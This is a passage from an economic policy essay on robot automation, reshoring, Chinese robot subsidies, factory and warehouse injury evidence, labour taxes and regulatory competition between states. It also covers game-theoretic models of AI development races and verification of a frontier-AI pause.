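Other economists have tried to isolate the effect of the robots themselves. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, studied Mexico, which makes many goods for American companies. Between 1990 and 2015, Mexican areas whose industries were more exposed to American robots lost employment relative to other areas. This is what one would expect if robots let American companies make at home what they had been buying from Mexico. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik (2021), in *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers*, measured reshoring as a shift from foreign to domestic inputs. Across manufacturing industries in many countries, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 3.5% more reshoring.

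In *Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity*, a study of Spanish manufacturers, Stapleton and Webb (2020) found that companies imported more from lower-income countries after adopting robots. The robots had made them more productive, so they expanded and needed more inputs of every kind.

These findings are compatible, because robots can lower the share of inputs that a company imports while raising the amount. Suppose a company spends $100 on inputs, $40 of it abroad. Robots let it do more of the work itself, and the foreign share drops to 36%. If lower costs let the company grow by a fifth, it spends $120 on inputs, about $43 of it abroad. It depends less on foreign suppliers for each product, but an embargo would interrupt more trade than before. The share probably matters more for economic sovereignty, because it determines how much of each product the company could still make.

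### How China subsidises robots

China has the most extensive automation subsidies that researchers have studied in detail. The central government sets the strategy, and city governments run most of the schemes. Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, searched a database of Chinese regulations and found 244 municipal policies from 2014 to 2023 that pay manufacturers part of the cost of buying or leasing robots. The number of municipalities with such a subsidy rose from two in 2014 to 93 by 2023, about a third of all municipalities.

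The subsidies typically cover between 5% and 30% of the cost and average about 17.5%. At that rate, a factory that buys ten robots at $40,000 each gets $70,000 back. About 85% of the policies set no conditions on the buyer's size or qualifications, but many set conditions on the robot. About 43% pay only for robots made by local manufacturers, and another 28% pay more for them. Such a rule can favour a robot from the same city over one from elsewhere in China, which helps the city's tax base but does not increase national independence.

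Robot makers also receive support. Unitree, which makes humanoid robots, disclosed about $11 million in tax relief for the first nine months of 2025 and $4.7 million in direct support, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*.

To estimate the effect of the buyers' subsidies, Ma compared 63 municipalities that introduced them by 2020 with 219 that did not. Because richer cities with more large factories were more likely to subsidise, Ma weighted the unsubsidised cities so that, as a group, they had followed the same trend as the subsidised cities before the policy began. Any later gap between the two groups is the estimated effect.

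After the subsidies began, applications for robotics patents rose by 13.6% and the number of robot-making companies by 29.5%. Large manufacturers increased their revenue by 7.8% and employment by 5.8%, but the number of new manufacturing companies fell by 14%. Ma's explanation is that large companies can borrow cheaply, so they buy more robots with the same percentage subsidy. This lets them cut costs and take customers from smaller rivals, so fewer people find it worth starting a manufacturing company.

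No city publishes how many robots its factories use, so Ma estimated adoption with a model of the Chinese economy. In the model, a 20% subsidy raises demand for robots by 65% and output by 1.2%, but lowers productivity by 2.4% because too much of the automation goes to companies that already had plenty. People are about 0.23% better off overall with a subsidy of up to 10%, and worse off once it exceeds 20%. The actual average subsidy is 17.5%. The calculation leaves out the sovereignty premium and any accidents involving the extra robots, so a government that cared about either would set a different rate.

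Subsidies did not start China's robot boom. By 2015, a year after the first two municipalities began paying buyers, China was already installing more than a quarter of the world's new robots. Cheng, Jia and colleagues calculated in *The Rise of Robots in China* (2019) that the country's stock of robots had grown by 38% a year since 2005. Some of the early subsidies were also wasted. Li and Chen reported in *Chinese robotics makers feast on government subsidies* (2016) that companies rushed to collect local grants, which raised some firms' profits by as much as 60%, and that badly designed schemes invited abuse.

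Results for the national programme, Made in China 2025, are also modest. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) examined the accounts of listed companies and found signs that those in the programme received more subsidies for innovation. Their productivity hardly improved, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. The extra innovation money may have replaced other subsidies, in which case the companies had little more to spend.

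China has nevertheless become less dependent on foreign robots. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed there in 2025, or 55%. That share fell from 57% a year earlier, however, as foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27% and domestic suppliers' by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). After ten years of a national robotics strategy, foreign companies still supply almost half of the market. The new five-year plan again emphasises technological self-reliance, and thousands of regional and industry plans must follow it, according to IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of New Five-Year Plan*.

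### The American debate

The United States has no national robotics strategy, and its main support for automation is a general tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. In April 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing to inform possible laws on automation (House Science Committee, *Robots Made in America*, 2026). Both industry witnesses stood to gain from the policies they proposed.

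Beard asked for tax credits, grants, cheap loans and government purchase guarantees, along with tariffs on subsidised foreign robots and a ban on Chinese ones in important factories. Nearly every item would increase the sales of a company like his or weaken its competitors. He argues that private money won't build the industry, because Chinese makers of robot parts are rumoured to earn margins of about 4%, which no American investor would accept. If the rumour is accurate, it is a good argument that American production needs support, but it doesn't show that the support would be worth what it costs.

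Burnstein (2026), president of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, also wants tax credits and says that the country "cannot reshore manufacturing at scale without a massive increase in robot adoption". He opposes tariffs on robots from allies such as Japan, South Korea and Germany because they would make automation too expensive for small companies. His disagreement with Beard reflects a conflict between two kinds of reshoring, since a tariff on robots may help bring robot-making home but raises the cost of bringing other production home.

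Helper, the only witness from outside the industry, would phase in domestic content requirements slowly. In her view, a tariff limited to Chinese robots would cost American factories little, because China supplied only 4.2% of robot imports in 2024, while Japan, Germany and South Korea together supplied almost 65%. She is doubtful about a special tax break for robots and thinks the money might do more good if spent on technical advice for small manufacturers, which often lack the staff to choose and install a robot. Subsidies can also fail if the factories lack customers. Helper mentions American protective equipment factories that received public money but no government commitment to buy their products.

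The witnesses also differ on oversight. Burnstein argues that standards written for robots fixed in place, away from workers, often don't suit AI-powered robots that move among people. He wants the government to help the industry develop new standards and govern itself. Helper wants the safety and standards agencies to have enough resources to write guidance, and would make public support for robots conditional on measurable improvements in health and safety. With that condition, a government could pursue reshoring without relaxing its rules. Self-governance would leave much more of the oversight to companies with a direct interest in fast adoption.

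Six months after the hearing, the president issued a proclamation ordering trade talks on robots. It was the third time in about three months that the administration had chosen talks over immediate tariffs after such an investigation, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). The earlier two covered wind turbines and commercial aircraft.

### Dependence on imported robots and parts

A country that replaces imported goods with imported robots still depends on foreign suppliers, but a cutoff would usually take longer to hurt it. Suppose robots last ten years and a country's robots are evenly spread in age. A year after an embargo on new robots, nine-tenths of them would still be working, provided spare parts and software support continued. An embargo on the goods would cut supply as soon as warehouses emptied. The threat to sovereignty also depends on who the supplier is, and it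 may be small for the United States, which imports most of its robots from allies.

The parts are a greater concern. Beard says the United States imports the overwhelming majority of its robot motors, gears, position sensors and motor controllers, mostly from a single strategic competitor. His own company, Standard Bots, calls itself America's largest industrial robot manufacturer, but he told Manufacturing Dive that it does final assembly in New York and hopes to make its robots entirely in America within about a year. Bob Little, formerly head of robotics strategy at Novanta, has also warned of shortages of American-made sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to 商傳媒.

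The machines that make those parts are also often foreign. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. American plants make many everyday models but import the most precise ones. Domestic output would have to grow by 63% to 83% to replace all the imports, even if demand stayed flat. Robots also depend on materials further up the supply chain, such as the rare earth magnets in their motors.

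Beard concedes in his proposals that the United States can't quickly make everything itself. He would ban Chinese robots from sensitive factories but let Chinese companies make components in the country through joint ventures. A disruption in China would no longer stop the supply of those parts, although Chinese companies might still hold the know-how.

This weakens the case for loosening safety rules to attract a factory. If the plant only assembles foreign parts, an embargo could still stop it, and the government would have accepted extra danger while gaining little independence. The model's sovereignty premium on such a product should therefore be small. A minister who counts new factories could easily set it too high.

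### Jobs in automated factories

Automated plants often compete with low-wage countries because they need few workers, which also limits the jobs they bring. Firooz and colleagues found almost no difference in employment between the industries that automated more and those that automated less. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik concluded that reshoring through automation doesn't raise low-skilled workers' wages or create jobs for them.

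Beard cites a more hopeful University of Minnesota study, which followed thousands of American manufacturers from 2010 to 2022. Those that adopted robots increased employment by 15% more than those that did not. But companies that are already growing are more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not have caused much of the difference. Even if they did, some of the new jobs may have come at the expense of competitors without robots. Ma's results for China show how this can happen, since large manufacturers there hired more people while fewer new companies opened.

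Helper expects the number of jobs to hold up because lower prices raise demand, but she worries about their quality. In 2024, a quarter of America's 9 million production workers earned less than $18 an hour, the starting wage at Walmart. She argues that manufacturers who say they can't find workers often can't find them at the wages they offer. Robots could make higher wages affordable, but workers would benefit only if companies shared the gains.

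A government that wants a secure supply of motors may not mind if the factory employs few people, but a government that promised voters jobs will find it much harder to defend the subsidy and any safety concession that came with it.

### Call centres

AI can replace offshore service work without anyone building a factory. A company that pays people in Manila to answer its customers can switch to a chatbot and stop sending that work abroad.

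AI could bring a lot of office work back from abroad. The Philippines, a leading destination for outsourcing, employs well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. If AI brings that work home, jobs should disappear first in the countries that take calls for foreign companies. Job losses in rich countries would instead suggest that chatbots were replacing domestic agents, which would not reduce dependence on foreign ones.

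Industry totals can hide such losses because they often count call centres together with firms that do accounting or other office work. Call centres could shrink while outsourcing as a whole grows. When an industry association publishes the totals, it also has an interest in making the industry look healthy.

Where chatbots do replace foreign agents, the gain in sovereignty depends on who supplies the AI. An American bank may be able to buy it from an American company. A German bank that replaces its agents in Manila with an American model imports less labour, but it then relies on a service that only a few companies offer, whereas many countries can provide agents.

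## Workers, voters and dependence on deployed systems

When companies bring production back to their home country using robots and few employees, fewer people inside the plant can press the government for safety. Automation takes some workers out of danger, but it also removes people who would have reported it. In the motor example, a government that counted only half the harm chose much laxer rules, so it matters who is left to make the government count all of it.

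### Injuries in factories and warehouses

The best American evidence suggests that factory robots make work safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, used injury records that OSHA collected from about 80,000 employers a year between 2005 and 2011. The records don't show which workplaces had robots, so Gihleb and colleagues estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots those industries later used nationwide. They used robot adoption in nine European countries to isolate the effect of better technology, because an American boom or slump could affect both robot purchases and injuries.

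An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers cut injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16%, and by 28% in manufacturing. These are rates per worker, so they don't fall just because a plant employs fewer people. Robots actually increased by only 0.37 per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies that they cut injuries by about 5%. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work showed no clear change, though employers may have reported those inaccurately.

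Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 people in Germany from 1994 to 2016 and tracked the robots in the industry where each had worked in 1994. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots made people 5% less likely to report a disability and 4% less likely to hold a physically demanding job.

In factories, robots reduced injuries overall without clearly changing the severe ones, but warehouses show almost the reverse pattern. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones in warehouses with robots. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), the comparison is with Amazon's traditional warehouses, and "severe" means an injury that makes someone miss work, such as a broken bone. The minor injuries are mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems,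 which often lead to lighter duties.

The most likely reason is that warehouse robots take over the walking and heavy lifting but leave people to pick items, which makes their work faster and less varied. Some workers in robotic warehouses reported targets two to three times as high as elsewhere, and Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the extra minor injuries to the pace.

Suppose a traditional warehouse has five severe and five minor injuries a year per 100 workers. By the study's percentages, a warehouse with robots would have three severe and almost nine minor injuries. A regulator who counts only missed workdays would see a large improvement, but one who counts every injury would see an increase from ten to about twelve. If each worker also picks twice as many items, minor injuries per item fall by about 11%. The company could then truthfully report fewer injuries per item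 even though its workers get hurt more often.

In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026), 75.7% of the claims involved robotic arms in collaborative use, where they share a workspace with people. This doesn't prove that such arms are more dangerous than fenced ones, because that comparison also requires the number of each in use and the hours people spent near them.

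### Whether safety gains depend on workers' influence

European research suggests that robots reduce injuries mainly where employees have some say in how companies use them. In IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, the economist Jelena Reljic describes a study of European industries between 2011 and 2019 by De Simone, Guarascio and herself. Growth in robot use was associated with about 4.3% lower death rates and 3.2% lower injury rates. The gains were larger in countries such as Germany and Austria, where works councils (elected bodies of employees) share in some decisions, and disappeared where management only had to consult the councils.

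In Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025), the same researchers describe an earlier version of the study, which grouped 18 countries by the strength of their unions and worker protections. It found no clear safety benefit from robots in the seven countries with the weakest protections, including Poland, Hungary and Greece. But it put Germany in the middle group, where the effect was weaker than in Finland, Denmark and Belgium. Both versions found gains only in high-tech industries, while most accidents happen in low-tech ones. Countries with strong worker representation differ from the others in many ways, so workers' influence may not be the reason robots improved safety there.

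China is a strong counterexample, because it doesn't allow independent unions. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Robots as Guardians*, estimate that robots account for about two-thirds of the fall in serious workplace accidents there between 2013 and 2019. They compared cities whose industries adopted many robots with those whose industries adopted few. Because Chinese officials have reasons to hide accidents, they also checked the official figures against a household health survey and web searches about injury compensation, and found effects in the same direction in all three. Robots can evidently prevent accidents without independent unions, at least where the work was very dangerous to begin with.

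### Complaints, unions and inspections

Even if robots prevent many injuries, inspectors still need to find out about the remaining hazards, which they often do through complaints. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang (2020) measured how much unions add to enforcement by comparing American workplaces where a union narrowly won an election to represent the staff with those where it narrowly lost. They used close elections because dangerous workplaces may be more likely to unionise, which would make a simple comparison of unionised and non-unionised workplaces misleading. They also took account of each workplace's earlier inspections, because the results of very close votes showed signs of manipulation.

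A union win led to about 7.2 more OSHA inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. The whole increase came from inspections that followed complaints, while the number of centrally planned inspections didn't change, as one would expect if unions help workers report hazards. A union win also made it 27 percentage points more likely that a union representative would accompany the inspector, and led to slightly more citations and penalties.

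Sojourner and Yang found no significant effect on injuries. Their injury data were poor, but they cite a study with better data that also found no effect. Unions clearly bring more enforcement, but nobody has shown that this enforcement makes workplaces safer.

A plant with very few employees may produce hardly any complaints, with or without a union. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of reporting a given hazard in a year. With 500 employees, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%, but with 20 it is 18%. The real gap may be smaller because the remaining staff are often technicians who understand the machines and are hard to replace, so each may be more likely to notice a fault and less afraid to report it.

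Planned inspections could fill some of the gap. OSHA carried out 17,170 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, about as many as it made in response to complaints, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*. Li and Singleton (2017) studied a programme that targeted workplaces whose past injury rates exceeded a cut-off, and found that inspections reduced injuries that led to missed work or restricted duties. But choosing workplaces by employee injuries would miss a nearly empty plant whose faulty software endangered its customers or neighbours. The number of OSHA inspectors also fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

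Company records can also substitute for workers' reports. A Senate HELP Committee inquiry published internal Amazon figures showing more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers during the 2019 Prime Day sale. An automated plant can also log every stop, fault and manual override, and a regulator with direct access to those logs might learn more than any single employee could report. But the owner usually decides what the machines log, and a technician may notice a tied-back safety gate that no sensor monitors.

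### Taxes on labour and machines

A government's tax system also affects how many people work in a plant. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that US taxes take 25.5% to 33.5% of labour income. The effective tax rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

About half of this fall came from more generous depreciation rules, which determine how soon a company can deduct a machine's price from its taxable profit. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and the profit tax is 21%. If the company deducts the whole price at once, it saves $21,000 in tax. If it spreads the deduction over five years, it saves the same amount in instalments, which are worth only about $17,200 today at 7% interest. Companies deduct wages immediately too, but wages are also subject to payroll and income tax.

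The tax gap is poor evidence of a sovereignty motive. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) traces the depreciation changes to a series of laws passed between 2002 and 2017, under presidents of both parties. The first of these laws came long before the current push for reshoring.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Their conference draft put them at 9% and 22%, so the figures depend heavily on the assumptions. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* disputes even the direction of the bias, because American law favours capital compared with a pure income tax but penalises it compared with a consumption tax. Robots also require the work of engineers, who often pay higher tax rates than the workers the robots might displace.

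A 2025 law extended tax breaks for investment. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* estimates that the law's changes to depreciation lowered the cost of using business assets by 2.3%, which should raise investment by about 1.4%. This slightly encourages automation in ordinary businesses as well as strategic ones.

Low taxes on machines may weaken a government's reason to relax safety rules. At a 30% labour tax, a plant with 500 workers earning $50,000 each brings in $7.5 million a year, while an automated plant with 20 such workers brings in $300,000. If those workers would otherwise be unemployed, the finance ministry gains far more from the plant with the larger workforce. It has little to gain from bending a safety rule to attract the automated plant, although an industry ministry that values domestic production might still want to.

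### The cost of withdrawing a system

Refusing to approve a system costs little before it is in use. Once production depends on it, withdrawing it may cost more than the harm the system causes. Suppose a fleet of robots has a fault that will cause $400 million of harm over its remaining life. If a safer fleet would have cost only $100 million more at the start, the government should have insisted on it. But if replacing the fleet now would cost $500 million, a government that compares the two sums will leave the faulty robots running. The manufacturer can work this out too, so a threat to ban the robots is less credible.

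The American programme to remove Chinese telecoms equipment shows how expensive and slow withdrawal can be. In March 2020, Congress set up a scheme to pay smaller carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American officials considered a spying risk. That September, the FCC published the carriers' estimate that replacement would cost about $1.8 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December, which looked sufficient.

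By July 2022, the FCC had accepted claims worth $4.98 billion, partly because Congress had made more carriers eligible. The FCC could pay the smallest carriers only about 40 cents of each approved dollar, and the larger ones nothing. Carriers had a year from their first payment to finish, but the FCC granted many extensions, and much of the equipment stayed in service. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, almost five years after it created the scheme.

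This happened even though the removal had support from both parties and carriers could buy replacements from European and South Korean companies. A government that found an ordinary safety fault in the only domestic make of robot might have neither advantage. It would also be acting against an industry it had paid to create, whereas Huawei and ZTE were foreign.

Software, however, is often easier to fix than telecoms equipment. Crews had to visit each site to replace radios and antennas, but a manufacturer may be able to correct a robot's program overnight. Regulators can also order a robot to run more slowly or keep it away from people while the manufacturer works on the fault. The threat of these milder orders is credible even when the threat of a complete ban is not. Governments can also protect their bargaining power by requiring a manual fallback or a second supplier before a system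 goes into use.

### What voters want

Workers who lose their jobs to robots may become a new source of political pressure. Gihleb and colleagues found that in the United States, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5% and the number of days people reported poor mental health by about 15%. They found no comparable effect on mental health in Germany, where research they cite indicates that robots did not cause disruptive job losses.

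People who lose their jobs to automation have reason to demand action, but stricter safety rules for machines wouldn't bring those jobs back. They might prefer tariffs, retraining or a rule that keeps a human operator beside each machine. Unions have reason to support such a rule both for safety and to protect jobs, which makes it easy for employers to dismiss their safety arguments as job protection. Unions also represent people who still work with the machines, and European unions objected when the EU eased its AI rules for machinery.

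The wider public already favours regulation. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, some 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development.

These large majorities are weak evidence of how voters would react to a particular factory. Neither question covered industrial robots or a rule that might send production to a rival country. People can also support a rule in a survey and then vote based on wages or prices.

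Voters may react more strongly when a system injures a member of the public than when it injures a factory worker. Factory workers usually receive training and can claim compensation through their employer, and few outsiders hear about their accidents. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to work near it, and other pedestrians can imagine being hit too. If voters do react this way, governments should find it easier to relax rules for machines in factories than for those in public places, even when the danger to each person is the same.

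## Competition between states over safety standards

Governments face pressure from rival states, mainly through prices, as well as from their own workers and voters. Economists call it regulatory competition when governments change their rules in response to other governments' rules. This competition can lower safety standards even when every government involved would rather keep them, but it can also raise standards.

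### How a rival's rules affect a home factory

In the earlier motor example, the import price is 100, the sovereignty premium is 30 and the automated cost is 85. The home government chooses a strictness of about 0.32, and home plants make 11.8 motors. If the country that supplies the imports relaxes its own safety rule by half of the full scale, its producers save 5 a motor. If competition makes them pass on the whole saving, the import price falls to 95.

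Under the old rule, home output would drop from 11.8 to 6.8. The home government therefore cuts strictness to 0.20, which raises output to only 8.0 and increases the expected harm per motor from 9.4 to 12.7.

That relaxation lowers home producers' costs by about 1.1, so the rival's producers now face cheaper competition too. If the rival's government weighs things the same way, it relaxes its standards by a further 0.02 or so. Each response is about a fifth as large as the one before it, so standards in the two countries settle somewhat lower instead of falling to zero.

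A rival state's better robots can put the same pressure on a government, but a treaty on safety standards would not relieve it.

### A two-country game

Suppose both countries can make motors, and each chooses between a strict rule (0.75) and a lax one (0.25). A lax rule saves a country's producers 5 per motor and lowers the price the other country's producers must match by 5. The table shows the home country's payoffs, calculated as in the one-country model. The other country's payoffs mirror these.

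| Home rule | Rival's rule | Home payoff at an automated cost of 85 | Home payoff at an automated cost of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 244 | 1,463 |
| Lax | Strict | 313 | 1,406 |
| Strict | Lax | 75 | 1,169 |
| Lax | Lax | 169 | 1,138 |

At a cost of 85, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by relaxing its standard, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had relaxed. When both relax, prices fall by as much as costs, so each country still makes 7.5 motors, but the harm from each motor rises from 1.25 to 11.25. Buyers save 5 per motor, which offsets only half of the added harm.

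At a cost of 60, each country does better by staying strict, whatever its rival does. Its home plants already make so many motors that a lax rule would add more harm across all of them than the few extra motors would be worth.

Strictness is always the better choice at automated costs below about 66, and the dilemma holds from about 71 to 92. Between 66 and 71, each country does best by matching the other, so one country's false belief that its rival has relaxed its standards is enough to make both relax. Such a mistake is plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a widespread American belief that China is already racing the United States to build AI far beyond human ability, although China's public statements and behavior don't clearly show this.

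The dilemma also depends on the sovereignty premium. Even at a cost of 85, a government with a premium below about 11 would stay strict whatever its rival did, because the extra motors wouldn't be worth the injuries. In this example, foreign competition weakens safety standards only when the government already places a high value on making the product at home.

### Weak standards as help for exporters

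In *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, Barrett (1994) studied pollution rules for industries in which a few large firms compete abroad. Barrett calls a standard weak if tightening it slightly would prevent more damage than it would cost. By this definition, the strategic motor industry's rules were weak at every automated cost in the earlier table.

Barrett shows that a government may choose a weak pollution standard to win business for its exporters. Suppose each country has one firm, which decides how much to produce. A weak standard lowers the home firm's costs, so the foreign firm expects it to produce more and cuts back its own output. The home firm gains profit at its rival's expense, and the government accepts more pollution for the sake of that gain.

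If the firms compete by setting prices, a strict standard can instead raise both firms' profits. It raises the home firm's costs and price, which lets the foreign firm charge more too. Ulph, in *Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade*, found that governments acting strategically in such a market set standards that are too strict.

Barrett finds that even where a weak standard helps, a subsidy for exports or research would improve competitiveness more efficiently. A government that can subsidise robots therefore has less reason to loosen the rules on them. It may still loosen them because a lax safety rule, unlike a subsidy, doesn't appear in the budget.

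The form of a rule can also affect whether states compete to weaken it. In the model in *Strategic Environmental Policy under Free Trade with Transboundary Pollution* (2007), free trade can start a race to the bottom, but not when governments cap the quantity of pollution.

### Races to build AI

In the motor game, a country that falls behind still has some motor plants, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the winner's choices matter. Each team's ability to build a powerful AI is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is enmity, or how much a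 team minds losing.

Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. With *n* equally careful teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut makes its AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

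*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose full safety.

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, neither team takes risks when all abilities are unknown. The chance of disaster rises to 33% if each team knows only its own ability and 42% if each knows both teams' abilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind skimps on safety. Governments that share information to build trust would therefore do better to reveal their safeguards than their research progress.

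Some experimental evidence suggests that competition encourages risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player race in which a safe move advances a player by 1.0 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe moves add to the risk that the player loses everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race of this kind were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they reacted to their opponent's previous choices. Lagging countries may be similarly tempted, although the participants didn't have to answer to voters and their choices couldn't injure anyone.

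Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three companies from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that each company puts into research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

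These numbers are part of a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%.

The companies race because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. One company can't do much about this alone. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. A voluntary safety accord that American companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model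 it doesn't slow the race.

Gan's model is about companies, but states also have reason to give too little weight to shared dangers. If a frontier model could cause a global catastrophe, the country that builds it would bear only part of the damage. Factory robot accidents, by contrast, mostly injure people in the country that wrote the safety rules. Its government may still give those injuries too little weight, but not because other countries bear them.

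### Agreements between rivals

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan also examines whether two countries could agree to pause frontier AI. In the paper's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6, so without inspections this is another prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat even if they fail to catch most cheating in time. A country caught in time gets the race payoff of 1.0, while one that isn't gets 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement.

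A pause gets harder to police as it goes on because computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but after two years it would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors must therefore find cheating sooner, and after 18.9 months doing so costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates are only illustrative.

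An agreement on factory robots would be easier in one respect, because no country could gain a decisive lead by secretly relaxing its rules for a few months. But enforcement would be hard to check, because a foreign government can read a safety law much more easily than it can find out how often inspectors visit.

### Evidence from labour and environmental rules

Evidence on labour standards suggests that states compete mainly by weakening enforcement. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's standards tend to fall when standards elsewhere fall. The link was clearer in enforcement than in laws. An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, covered 148 developing countries and found the strongest competition where standards were already low.

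Research in this field often measures standards by workers' rights to organise and bargain, so it is only indirect evidence about machine safety. But it suggests that comparing safety laws would miss much of any race to the bottom.

Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom? Employment Protection and Foreign Direct Investment*, found that looser rules on dismissing workers attracted more foreign investment and that countries undercut one another's rules. Dismissal rules matter less to an automated plant with 20 employees than to a plant with 500, so automation may weaken this competition and strengthen competition over rules for machines.

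Economists have also asked whether strict environmental rules push dirty industries into "pollution havens", countries with lax rules. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, found that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. Both findings fit the motor model, in which safety costs matter most when margins are thin, since an average across all industries would hide the few where governments have most reason to relax their standards.

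### Large markets that pull standards up

A large market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere. Vogel (1995), in *Trading Up*, called this the California effect, after the state whose strict limits on car emissions spread to other parts of the United States. Once carmakers have designed a car for California, they lose little if other places adopt the same limits, and they may even welcome them because they burden competitors that haven't adapted.

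In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2020) describes how companies that must follow EU rules to sell in Europe often follow them everywhere, because this is cheaper than making several versions. The effect is strongest when the market is too large to abandon and separate versions are expensive. It should therefore be stronger for a robot's physical guards than for its software, which a manufacturer can more easily change from one country to the next.

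The upward pull on standards is also stronger for products than for the way factories make them. A robot maker selling in Europe has to build in the safeguards Europe requires. But buyers can't tell from an imported motor whether the factory cut the power before a mechanic reached into a machine. Foreign buyers therefore put little pressure on a country to keep its lockout rules strict, even though foreign competition pushes it to reduce the cost of those rules.

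Trade may also raise standards by making countries richer. In the model in Im and McLaren's *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, every country chooses stricter labour standards with trade than without it. Standards can then rise or fall as more countries enter world trade.

### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

American politicians often argue as if their country were in a prisoner's dilemma with China. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden AI developers with European-style rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even for a country that cares only about its own security. In terms of the motor game, Abiri disputes the payoffs. If deregulation brings no real advantage, a country should stay strict whatever its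 rival does.

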